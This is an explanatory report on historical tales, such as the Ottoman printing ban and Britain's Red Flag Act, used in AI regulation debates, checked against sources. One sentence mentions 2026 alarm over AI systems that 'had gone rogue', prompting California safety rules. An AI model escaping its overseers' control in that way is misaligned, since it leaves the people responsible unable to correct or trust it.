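# How accurate are the historical tales told in debates about regulating AI?

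## The tales and the arguments that use them

People debating how far governments should regulate artificial intelligence often tell a short story about an earlier technology, such as the printing press or the nuclear reactor, and draw a conclusion about AI from it. An opponent of new rules may cite the British law that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of early motor vehicles. A supporter may cite thalidomide, the sedative that injured thousands of unborn children before governments demanded stricter tests. In this report, a *tale* is any such story, true or false, told to support a conclusion about regulating AI.

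Seven historical tales recur in debates about regulating AI: the Ottoman ban on printing, the Red Flag Act, the Asilomar meeting of biologists, the early rules for aviation, nuclear licensing, thalidomide and drug approval, and the internet of the 1990s. Ministers, scientists, columnists and advocacy groups tell them, often in a sentence or two. Whether the events happened as told is a separate question from how much they would prove about AI if they did.

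### The rules in dispute

Much of the American argument goes back to one California bill, SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. It covered "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, which it defined as those that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down completely. A new Board of Frontier Models would have helped to oversee them. The bill stopped short of licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it.

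Some critics of California's SB 1047 thought it too weak. It covered only models that passed both its computing and cost thresholds, and because computing gets cheaper every year, a model of the same size would eventually cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Other critics thought the bill too burdensome for start-ups that could not afford to comply and for developers who publish their models openly and feared liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

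The states have since favored disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

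In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In December the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Opponents of state AI rules want Congress to curb them, and they also use historical comparisons. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* calls the spread of state rules an "AI Articles of Confederation", after the loose charter that bound the American states before the Constitution.

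The European Union chose a single broad statute, the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavy duties on the high-risk ones. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, contrasts the delay with the hurry of American legislators.

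The American federal arrangement is harder to describe because it is voluntary on paper. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

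### Three uses for a tale

Writers can use a historical tale to argue against a rule. In Human Progress' *Don't Slam the Brakes on Technological Progress*, a columnist who opposes limits on driverless cars writes that American cities kept requiring human lift operators for decades after automatic lifts had become safer and cheaper. The columnist says the rule saved a few thousand jobs at building owners' expense.

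A tale can also warn against having no rule, as Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) does with the history of car safety. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968 or airbags in all new passenger cars until 1998, although engineers had shown in the 1950s that airbags could work. Each time, manufacturers objected that the requirement was premature and would kill innovation, and deaths fell substantially once the rules changed.

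A teller may also find in history a model to copy. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, recommends Franklin Roosevelt's approach to the stock markets. Roosevelt turned down two senators who had urged him to more or less take over the banks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 instead set up supervised self-regulation, with bodies in which financial firms write and enforce their own rules while a federal commission approves their decisions. Gruver, a retired partner at Goldman Sachs, wants Congress to build the same system for AI companies.

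These uses need different evidence. Someone who warns against a rule has to show that the rule caused the loss, not just that the loss came after it. The seat-belt argument depends on a claim about what would have happened if Washington had acted sooner. Gruver has to show more than either, because a past approach is worth copying only if it worked and if AI resembles the old case in whatever made it work.

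### The seven tales

The Ottoman ban on printing is the earliest event in these tales. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told the story at a business forum in Abu Dhabi on 28 November 2023. In his version, Sultan Selim I banned the printing press in 1515 because calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and advisers preferred to ban the unknown technology and see what it did to other societies. The story ends with the Middle East going without printing for 200 years and losing its lead in learning. Al Olama compared the motives for the ban to present worries about AI, chiefly job losses and misinformation, and concluded that overregulation can ruin a society's standing.

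Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, tells the same tale to defend open models, which outsiders can download and adapt. In a 2024 podcast, transcribed as CEO Interviews' *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024), LeCun said he had attributed the ban to religious and political control until Al Olama told him about the calligraphers. LeCun's version is narrower than Al Olama's because it limits the ban to printing in Arabic.

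In 2026 LeCun used the tale to argue against safety restrictions. TechCentral.ie reported that at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris he compared the American action against Anthropic's models to banning the printing press. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called people who would block AI because they think it dangerous "medieval obscurantist". He made the comparison again in a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun has a stake in the matter because he promotes Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model across many countries.

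Supporters of AI regulation also use the history of printing, and they draw on the same year, 1515, as its opponents. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* describes how Pope Leo X could not control presses scattered across Europe and so controlled the books they printed. It recommends overseeing the effects of AI rather than the thousands of individual models, with audits, transparency and the closest attention to the riskiest uses.

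The Red Flag Act is the tale told most often. The Human Progress column, which The Times first published on 17 September 2025, responds to the American senator Josh Hawley, who had said that only humans should drive cars and trucks. The columnist writes that in 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to 2 miles an hour in towns and 4 in the country, and required a man to wave a red flag in front of them. According to the column, the carriage and railway lobbies backed the law, and it stunted any early car industry. The columnist concludes that "safety" rules for driverless cars and AI will protect incumbents at the public's expense. Doug Kelly, who heads an advocacy group called the American Edge Project, argues in DC Journal that the United States would hand the lead to China by "red flagging" AI.

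AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) says flag-bearers walked ahead of cars in America as well as Europe, and it draws a subtler lesson from the tale. It argues that lawmakers knew the danger of runaway horses, so they wrote a rule for that danger and applied it to cars, which drivers could control far better. Regulators of AI may likewise be managing the risks of some older technology. This argument is about how people choose rules, so it could hold even if the flag never delayed a car.

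People who want AI developers to stop tell the story of Asilomar. In the usual telling, biologists who had just learned to splice genes halted some of their own experiments in 1974, met the next year at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and wrote safety rules under which the work went on without disaster. The story is used to support a moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt for a limited time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful models. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, draws a parallel between that call and the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering. The idea was still under discussion on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government about its plans for an international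 moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). But because the biologists wrote their own rules, the same history can also be used to argue for self-regulation without any statute.

Supporters and critics of regulation both cite aviation as well. Supporters recall that early aeroplanes crashed often, that governments began to license pilots and inspect aircraft, and that flying became one of the safest ways to travel. They conclude that safety rules can help a young industry grow. LeCun objects to restricting access, but he has compared AI's risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation made safe, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Chisholm, writing in October 2026, asks how long commercial flight would have taken if today's regulators had been around for the Wright brothers. He cites drones, which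 American rules require operators to keep within sight unless they obtain a waiver. A 2025 proposal to loosen this limit has yet to take effect. Large companies such as Amazon can absorb the cost of seeking approval more easily than start-ups can.

Opponents of licensing AI say that American regulators kept adding requirements for nuclear power stations until utilities stopped ordering reactors, and the country burned coal and gas instead. In Chisholm's summary, overregulating one of the safest energy sources keeps more harmful fossil fuels burning. On this view, the harm from licensing AI would be hard to see because it would consist of benefits that people never receive.

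Others treat the control of nuclear weapons as a model to imitate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that AI should be overseen by an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 and is central to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Vermeer gives that idea qualified support. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only ten states have ever acquired one, although dozens could have. But a similar structure would suit AI only if the technology threatens broad harm, takes large resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Altman's argument need not contradict Chisholm's, because Chisholm is talking about electricity.

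Thalidomide is the classic warning against having no rule or one that is too weak. Pregnant women in many countries took the drug around 1960, and thousands of their children were born with malformed limbs. In the United States, a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval, and in 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug works before selling it. People who cite this history conclude that somebody other than the developer should test a powerful AI model before its public release. In a 2026 essay, Chisholm responds with the argument economists know as the drug lag. A drug that kills a patient leads to hearings and headlines, but a drug that arrives years late does not, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. He argues that regulators therefore lean towards delay, and that AI regulators would too.

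The internet of the 1990s is the favourite example of people who want few new rules for AI. They say the American government regulated the new network lightly, leaving most decisions to firms and existing law, and that the world's most valuable technology companies grew up as a result. Vermeer accepts part of the lesson and thinks a governance model like the internet's may suit AI that poses minimal risk. LeCun told a different version in his 2026 speech at the United Nations. In the late 1990s, he said, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems, but within a few years free, open-source software on ordinary hardware had wiped out those products. He expects AI to go the same way and wants governments to speed up the change. His story is about competition between suppliers and includes no regulator, so it cannot show that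 light regulation produced the boom.

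## How to check a tale, shown on the Ottoman ban on printing

Most tales about regulation pack several claims into a sentence or two. When Omar Al Olama says that a sultan banned printing in 1515 and that the Middle East then lost its lead in learning, he makes one claim about an event and another about its effect. He also implies that the region would have done better without the ban. Any of these could be false while the others are true, so it pays to take them one at a time. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

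1. Did it happen as told?
2. Did the rule cause the outcome?
3. Was the outcome better or worse than the likely alternative?
4. How did the teller choose the case?
5. Is AI alike in the respect that matters?

### Where to look for answers

A reader who wants to know whether an event happened as told can start with the text of the rule, then turn to records from the time, such as parliamentary debates, petitions and officials' letters. British and American statutes of the past two centuries are in print, along with many of the debates on them, so a reader can often check a tale about one of these statutes in an afternoon. Checking a tale about an older or foreign rule usually takes a specialist who reads the language.

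A reader can check a tale without a specialist by following the footnotes back. The tale fails if each writer relies on an earlier one and the chain ends with somebody who lived long after the event and named no source. It is also a bad sign if the date changes from one telling to the next, or if motives and conversations appear only in late versions. A claim that the surviving sources do not support is a *myth*, however often people repeat it. Somebody may yet find a document that supports it, but until then nobody should base an argument on it.

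A real rule can have had very little effect. Useful evidence includes whether the outcome began before the rule, whether officials enforced it, and how people outside its reach fared. Economic historians are good sources because they have usually debated rival explanations, such as high costs or weak demand. If the outcome continued for decades after the government dropped the rule, other causes were probably involved.

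Even a rule that did cause the outcome may have been worth having. Whether it was depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would probably have happened had the rule been absent or different. Historians can't look this up, so they estimate it by comparing the country with a similar one that lacked the rule, or with itself before and after the rule. A fair estimate counts the harm the rule prevented as well as the harm it caused. People who tell these tales most often go wrong by comparing the real past with an ideal one.

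A tale can mislead through *selection effects*, the distortion that arises when people remember cases because they make a good story. A reader can check for this by looking for similar rules that ended differently and seeing whether the teller mentions them. The comparison with AI depends on whatever made the old case turn out as it did. If AI lacks that feature, the comparison fails, even if the two technologies are alike in other ways.

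Truth, cause and counterfactual need to be checked separately for each tale. Choice and likeness are easier to judge across all seven tales together, because a single tale cannot reveal a pattern of selection and the same facts about AI bear on every comparison.

### Two tellers, one witness

Al Olama's version, as Hetzner reported it, is a good one to check because it names a sultan, a year and the three groups that wanted the ban: calligraphers, religious scholars and the sultan's advisers. Al Olama was attacking overregulation but did not oppose regulation itself. Two months later, in TIME's *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), he wrote that governments "cannot afford to wait for an AI catastrophe to regulate it".

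Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that the Ottoman Empire banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. According to the transcript from CEO Interviews, he said people in the empire could still print in Latin or Hebrew, and he described the calligraphers as a corporation so powerful that it ran a big part of the empire. He got the claim about the calligraphers from Al Olama, so the two men count as one source on that point.

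His 2026 speeches were less precise. At VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal, he said that both the Catholic Church and the Ottomans resisted the printing press. In Belshaw's transcript of the United Nations speech, he names no country.

### The search for a decree

Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, came across the ban while reading for a graduate examination. According to a 2002 volume, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 for everyone except Christians and Jews. She had read many Ottoman decrees but had never seen this one. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, reported what she found when she searched for the decree. Her former teacher, Ann Blair (2023), later retraced the search step by step in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*.

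Schwartz began with the modern literature and found the ban mentioned throughout. The historian Bernard Lewis had done much to give the claim authority, in English and in Arabic translation. Writers mentioned four decrees. Schwartz found evidence that two of them existed, and neither banned printing.

Murad III issued the earlier decree in 1588. He ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been opening their shipments by force and paying little or nothing for the goods. The text survives because the Medici press in Rome appended it to an Arabic edition of Euclid (Leber 2025, *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*). The other decree, from 1727, permitted a press in Istanbul.

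The tale depends on two decrees, one by Bayezid II in the 1480s and one by his son Selim I in 1515. Nobody has produced the text of either. Schwartz followed the citations back to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a Franciscan priest and geographer. Thevet wrote that in 1483 Bayezid forbade the Turks to use printed books on pain of death, and that Selim confirmed the order in 1515.

Thevet wrote 69 years after Selim's supposed order and offered no evidence. He had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. Blair adds that he was colourful and unreliable, and that another man sued him for publishing that man's account of a voyage to Brazil without credit.

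Thevet's sentence also differs from the modern tale. It concerns the use of printed books and does not mention presses, calligraphers, scholars or cautious advisers. Istanbul had no press to ban in 1483, since its first press issued its first book ten years later. A reference page called *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* dates the decree to 1484 instead and says that Bayezid forbade Turks to operate a press, which Thevet never claimed.

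Schwartz found a better-placed witness, who denied that printing was banned. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli had fought the Ottomans in the late seventeenth century, lived among their soldiers as a prisoner and learned their language. He wrote that the Turks did not print their books, but that people were wrong to believe the law forbade it. He said the Turks did not want to deprive copyists of their living, and that Constantinople alone had 90,000 of them. That figure is hard to believe, because İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* cites an eighteenth-century estimate of 6,000 scribes in the city.

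Marsigli's remark is probably the closest thing in the record to Al Olama's claim about calligraphers. But he made it about 165 years after Selim's supposed decree, and he offered it to explain why no ban was needed.

People nonetheless kept repeating the rumour. In the late eighteenth century an official of the French royal library cited an ordinance of 1515 and referred to manuscript notes that nobody has been able to identify. Schwartz suspected that he too got the story from Thevet. Nineteenth-century Ottoman writers then took it up. Ahmed Cevdet Pasha, the first of them to write about the history of Ottoman printing, thought that Europeans had resisted the press more strongly than Ottomans had. But he blamed a religious faction for slowing its spread, and he and others used the history to argue that a modern state had to limit the influence of religion.

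Europeans liked the story because it made the East look backward. Twentieth-century historians inherited it from both sides, and it looked well supported because so many people had repeated it. In her abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, Schwartz also criticises asking why the Ottomans did not print, because the question takes Europe's experience as the standard.

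### Could there have been a ban in practice?

The lack of a surviving decree does not prove that no sultan issued one. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post he updated over several years, asks how many decrees of any kind survive from those reigns. He accepts that the evidence for the two decrees is poor, but still concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", because foreigners wanted to set up presses and no Muslim press appeared before 1727.

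Two sixteenth-century travellers partly support him. Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, an ambassador to the Ottoman court, wrote in 1560 that the Turks had eagerly adopted European cannon but would not print, because they thought their scriptures would cease to be scriptures if printed. He was describing reluctance, not a law. Nicolas de Nicolay, a Frenchman, comes closer to describing a law. He wrote that Jewish exiles from Spain and Portugal printed in Greek, Latin, Italian, Spanish and Hebrew but "are not permitted to print the Turkie or Arabian tongue".

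The historian John-Paul Ghobrial reads Nicolay as describing a limit on non-Muslims who wanted to print in the language of their rulers. If he is right, we can learn little from Nicolay about what a Muslim printer could have done. Nicolay's account still gives some support to LeCun's narrower version, though not to Al Olama's, because some rule or custom probably did keep the existing presses from printing in Arabic script. But Nicolay did not date this restriction to 1515 or trace it to calligraphers.

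### Who printed, and when

The claim that the Middle East went without printing is wrong. İstanbul Tarihi, a history of Istanbul, gives dates for the Jewish, Armenian and Greek presses, and *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) gives the dates for Aleppo.

| First printing | Printers | Place | What they printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | David and Samuel Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain | Istanbul | A code of Jewish law |
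| 1567 | Apkar of Tokat, an Armenian trained in Italy | Istanbul | Calendar, grammar and prayer books |
| 1627 | Nikodemos Metaxas, a Greek who had printed in London | Istanbul | A religious polemic; the Jesuits had the press closed a year later |
| 1706 | Athanasios Dabbās, a Christian churchman | Aleppo | Christian religious books in Arabic |
| 1729 | İbrahim Müteferrika and Mehmed Said Efendi, Muslims | Istanbul | A dictionary, then histories and works of geography and science |

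Istanbul ranked with Venice and Amsterdam as a centre of Jewish printing until the seventeenth century, and its Jewish presses issued some 800 titles. Dabbās was printing in Arabic in the Ottoman Empire two decades before a Muslim press had permission to open. There are also block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s, although forgers may have printed them.

The narrower fact behind the tale is that Muslims in the empire did not run a press until the 1720s, more than 270 years after Gutenberg. According to Sabev's *The Müteferrika Press* (2025), that press was the first that Muslims founded and ran anywhere in the Islamic world. It was a private business with strong official support. Müteferrika, a convert from Transylvania, wrote a treatise for the court on the benefits of printing. The şeyhülislam, the empire's chief religious authority, then gave a legal opinion in favour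 of printing, on condition that educated people read the proofs. In 1727 Ahmed III issued his decree, naming three judges and the head of a dervish lodge to oversee the proofreading.

The permission did not cover religious law, commentary on the Quran, the traditions of the Prophet or theology. The decree does not clearly ban religious printing, though writers often describe it that way. In the English translation that Pearse reprints, the sultan recalls that Müteferrika left those subjects out of his own request. He may have done so because he knew they would be refused. Sabev leaves open whether the authorities forbade religious books or the founders never meant to print them.

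It is also unclear how much a printer needed the sultan's permission. Schwartz thought that Müteferrika used the decree to promote his press, since he printed it in his first book, much as the Medici had printed Murad's decree. But Müteferrika also obtained a treatise's worth of arguments, a religious ruling and a royal order before he printed a dictionary, which is more than people usually do for publicity. Official approval mattered in 1727, whether or not any law had required it before.

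### What held printing back

Printing did not take off once the sultan gave permission, as it should have if a prohibition had been the main obstacle. Between 1729 and 1742 the Müteferrika press produced 17 works in 12,500 copies, about 735 of each. After Müteferrika's death two former judges took over the business, reprinted the dictionary and closed. Another official revived the press in the 1780s, lost money, and agreed to print more only if the state paid. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century.

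İstanbul Tarihi concludes that there were too few readers to support a press and that the clergy therefore did not delay printing. Çalışkan questions this explanation from weak demand, though he reports that many professional historians now accept it. But the press sold dictionaries and histories, and its permission did not cover subjects such as the law and theology that scholars and students worked with. Poor sales of a history therefore do not show how a cheap printed law manual would have sold.

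Arabic was also hard to set in type because its letters join and change shape according to their neighbours, and early European type-cutters did not understand the script. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) notes that the Arabic books they printed in the sixteenth century proved unsaleable. Readers used to fine handwriting found them ugly. These books came from abroad, so an Ottoman ban on presses cannot explain why they failed.

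Economists make the best case that the state obstructed printing. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that sultans held printing back to protect their own revenue. In their model, subjects pay taxes more readily when respected people, such as religious scholars, vouch for the ruler. A new technology raises the country's output, but it may also weaken the people who vouch for him.

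Let x be how much the ruler lets people use the technology, where x = 1 means no use. Output is proportional to x. The share of output he can collect is proportional to e^(gx), where g is negative if the technology undermines his supporters. His revenue is then proportional to x · e^(gx), which peaks at x = −1/g.

When g is positive or only slightly negative, the ruler does best by letting the technology spread freely. When g is below −1, he does best by suppressing it. In between, he allows some uses and forbids others. Suppose that g = −0.5 and that unrestricted use would quadruple output (x = 4). The ruler's revenue is 0.61 units with no use, 0.54 with unrestricted use and 0.74 with enough use to double output (x = 2), so he allows only that much.

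This would explain why the same sultans adopted firearms quickly. Guns raised revenue and strengthened the army, which also upheld the ruler's authority. On the economists' account, rulers allowed printing in the eighteenth century because they had found other sources of legitimacy by then. Their permission, which left out religious books, also looks much like the model's middle case. But the argument assumes that the Ottomans regulated printing heavily, and without the two decrees there is little evidence of this. The model offers a motive for restricting printing, but it would take documents to show that a sultan acted on it.

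### The calligraphers and the scholars

Al Olama is less accurate about who opposed the press than about the dates. Başaran tested the old view that scholars and calligraphers opposed it, using Ottoman archives, early printed books and travellers' accounts, and found that people from both groups worked for it. Scholars ran the press after Müteferrika died, chose textbooks for it and corrected the proofs. In 1831 the sultan put Mehmed Esad Efendi, a high-ranking scholar whose father had headed the booksellers' guild, in charge of the state's printing.

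Calligraphers drew the models from which craftsmen cut Arabic type, including a set made in 1791 for a school of engineering. They got more work after lithography reached Istanbul in 1831, because lithographic printers needed someone to write out the text by hand. Some calligraphers also took part in the illegal printing of religious texts, which would be surprising if their guild was determined to keep the press out. Copyists continued to produce and sell manuscripts into the twentieth century.

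There were quarrels, but Başaran argues that they were about who got the jobs. Esad Efendi resented Alexandre Blaque, who edited the French edition of the official gazette, and suggested to the sultan that Blaque was embezzling its money. Esad Efendi wanted fewer foreigners at the press but did not object to the press itself.

Most of Başaran's evidence comes from the nineteenth century, when the state already owned a press and was hiring. People who adapt to a technology once it has arrived may still have fought to keep it out, and Marsigli thought that concern for the copyists kept printing out in his day. Başaran also repeats, without endorsing, the traditional account that the authorities excluded religious books from Müteferrika's permission to appease the calligraphers. İstanbul Tarihi accepts that account, even though it denies that scribes delayed the press.

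### What remains of the tale

The decree of 1515 is a myth, and so is the scene in which calligraphers, scholars and advisers put their fears to Selim. The evidence contradicts a ban on all printing, because presses operated in Istanbul for most of the period. Al Olama's tale therefore did not happen as he told it. LeCun's version, which limits the ban to Arabic, is better supported, since Nicolay reported something similar and Muslims did adopt the press late. But no decree supports his 200-year ban, and his only source for the calligraphers is Al Olama.

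Experts disagree about what delayed Ottoman printing. Weak demand, poor type, rulers' interests and the copyists' livelihoods could each have contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because each would have held printing back. Books sold poorly after printing was permitted in 1727, which suggests that the lack of permission was not the only obstacle.

People who tell the tale have given the least attention to what would have happened without the ban. Al Olama assumes that earlier printing would have kept the Middle East ahead in learning. Yet the empire's Jewish and Armenian presses printed mostly religious books, so having presses was not enough to create a centre of science. Europe restricted printing too. Coşgel and colleagues note that the scribes' guild in Paris delayed the press for 20 years and that the Catholic Church restricted books it thought heretical. England also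 regulated its presses, and McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) describes a study of how people there tried to prevent monopoly and censorship. LeCun himself told Fridman that printing brought Europe 200 years of religious conflict, although he thinks printing was well worth having.

A debater could still accurately say that Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing in Arabic script until 1727, when a sultan permitted a private press that kept to non-religious books. But that would be a warning against protecting existing trades only if printing was restricted to protect copyists, and historians have not established that it was.

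## The Red Flag Act and the British motor industry

Anyone can read the Red Flag Act and the debates that led to it, whereas nobody has found Selim's decree. An afternoon's reading is enough to establish what British law required of early motor vehicles. The law's effect on British car makers is harder to establish, and historians disagree about it.

The Human Progress column gives the correct speed limits. The flag requirement was real too, but Parliament dropped it in England before anyone had built a petrol car.

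### A law for traction engines

In the 1860s, Parliament had in mind traction engines, heavy steam engines that hauled loads by road and travelled from farm to farm to plough and thresh. The *Locomotive Act 1861* capped the tolls that turnpike trusts, the bodies that ran many main roads, could charge for these engines. It also limited the engines to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns, required a crew of two, and let the Home Secretary restrict their use wherever they caused danger.

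Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned road engines but had confined them to the night in several districts, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. Residents liked this, but farmers complained because they needed to move the engines by day. In the Lords debate, also in Hansard, Lord Kinnaird protested that he had two engines and farms five miles apart, and expected to give the engines up if the night rule stayed. The Earl of Hardwicke, who moved the new bill in the Lords, said the Home Secretary's powers had almost stopped road traction and that the bill was meant to remedy this.

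The Red Flag Act began as an attempt to help locomotive users. Hansard lists three MPs as the bill's sponsors and gives its object as regulating locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". The bill took away the Home Secretary's power but in return made the fixed rules much tighter, lowering the speed limits to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns and raising the required crew to three. The final Act, reprinted in part in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, required one of the three to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag and warn riders and drivers of horses.

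The flag seems to have been a late addition. No speaker mentions one in the Commons committee or at the Lords second reading, though Hardwicke went through the rules one by one. The Earl of Carnarvon understood that the man in front would signal with his hand. The Lords then sent the bill to a select committee, which probably added the flag. The distance rule also changed. MPs had voted 90 to 32 that the man could be at most 60 yards ahead, and Carnarvon objected that he might then walk five yards in front and warn nobody. The Act instead required him to be at least 60 yards ahead.

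The dangers MPs described were real for the machines of the day. The bill allowed engines 9 feet wide and weighing 14 tons, on lanes that were sometimes only 12 feet across and bridges that might not bear them. Grey recalled fatal accidents. Others thought the fear was exaggerated. One member said engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident, and another thought an engine going 10 miles an hour in London would obstruct traffic less than one going 2.

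The 1865 Act was passed two decades before Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler brought out their petrol vehicles, so it was not an attempt to hold back the motor car. It applied to cars because it covered any vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so a light carriage with a petrol engine counted as a locomotive.

### What happened to the flag in 1878

Popular accounts disagree about when the flag requirement ended. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) puts its end in 1878. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says the 1878 Act let local authorities decide whether to require a flag. It also says that Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, annoyed the police by having his young son carry a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it.

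Politicians in the 1890s also wrongly said that the law required a red flag. In May 1895 the MP Dadabhai Naoroji told the Commons that the requirement was still in force (Hansard). A year later Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of reforming the law, said a person had to walk 20 yards ahead "waving a red flag in his hand" (Hansard).

Chaplin had combined the distance in the 1878 Act with the flag in the 1865 Act. The 1878 Act replaced the paragraph of the 1865 Act that had required a flag. Under the new paragraph, one of the three attendants still had to walk in front, but only 20 yards ahead and without a flag, and his job was to help horses past if they needed it.

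The Worcester account may be partly true, because the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* let counties make bylaws regulating locomotives on their roads, and a county might have tried to use one to require a flag. But the section on bylaws does not mention a flag, and the Worcester account names no county that required one. The change applied only in England, because the Act did not extend to Scotland or Ireland.

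Parliament dropped the flag because it worked badly. In an 1877 debate, a speaker said a committee had heard evidence that it frightened horses "to a considerable extent" (Hansard). In an 1878 debate, Colonel Beaumont, an MP who wanted a smaller crew, told the Commons that the flagman's duty appeared to be "to frighten the horses first and render assistance afterwards" (Hansard). The minister, George Sclater-Booth, said in the same debate that everyone agreed on getting rid of the flag. He had discussed the rules on and off for two years with people who made and used the engines.

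The police enforced the rule while it lasted. The Hertford Mercury & Reformer's *Waving (or not) of a red flag* reports the prosecution of an engine owner at Watford in June 1876. A police inspector had found the owner's man about 125 yards ahead of the engine with something rolled up under his arm.

| Period | Crew | Person in front | Speed limit, country and town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–1865 | Two | None | 10 and 5 mph |
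| 1865–1878 | Three | 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | 4 and 2 mph |
| 1878–1896, England | Three | 20 yards ahead, no flag | 4 and 2 mph |
| From November 1896, vehicles under three tons | No special rule | None | 14 mph at most, cut to 12 by regulation |

### Petrol cars under the old rules

By 1895 ministers accepted that the law made no sense for cars. George Shaw-Lefevre, who introduced the first reform bill that June, said that Parliament had aimed the rules at traction engines and that they "practically prohibited" light carriages like those used in Paris. He listed the speed limits, the crew of three and a licence fee of £10 for every county in which the owner used the vehicle (Hansard).

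Some people openly ignored the rules. In August 1895 an MP told the Commons that Evelyn Ellis's petrol car had carried four people the 56 miles from Micheldever to Datchet in five and a half hours, on a halfpenny-worth of petroleum an hour. That is about 10 miles an hour, two and a half times the legal limit. The MP cited the trip as a reason to change the law. Another member accused him of using the order book for advertising, but according to Hansard, nobody in the exchange mentioned the offence.

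Mr Arnold, a Kent motorist who had imported a Benz from Germany, was less lucky. On 20 January 1896 a constable at Paddock Wood saw him drive past with one other person at what the constable judged to be 8 miles an hour, and caught up with the car half an hour later. Arnold produced a licence for a four-wheeled carriage. The constable told him there should have been three people in charge of the car, one of them walking in front. He did not ask for a flag, which Chaplin wrongly believed the law still required.

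Arnold faced four summonses. Motor Sport, drawing on a Kent newspaper, gives the fines as 5 shillings on the first and 1 shilling on each of the others, but court costs brought the total to £4 6s. Traction engine drivers were also fined. *Breach of the Locomotive Act*, in the Mexborough and Swinton Times, reports that in April 1895 Doncaster magistrates fined one 10 shillings for doing 3½ miles an hour in the town. He said it was a bank holiday and he was doing his best to get out of it.

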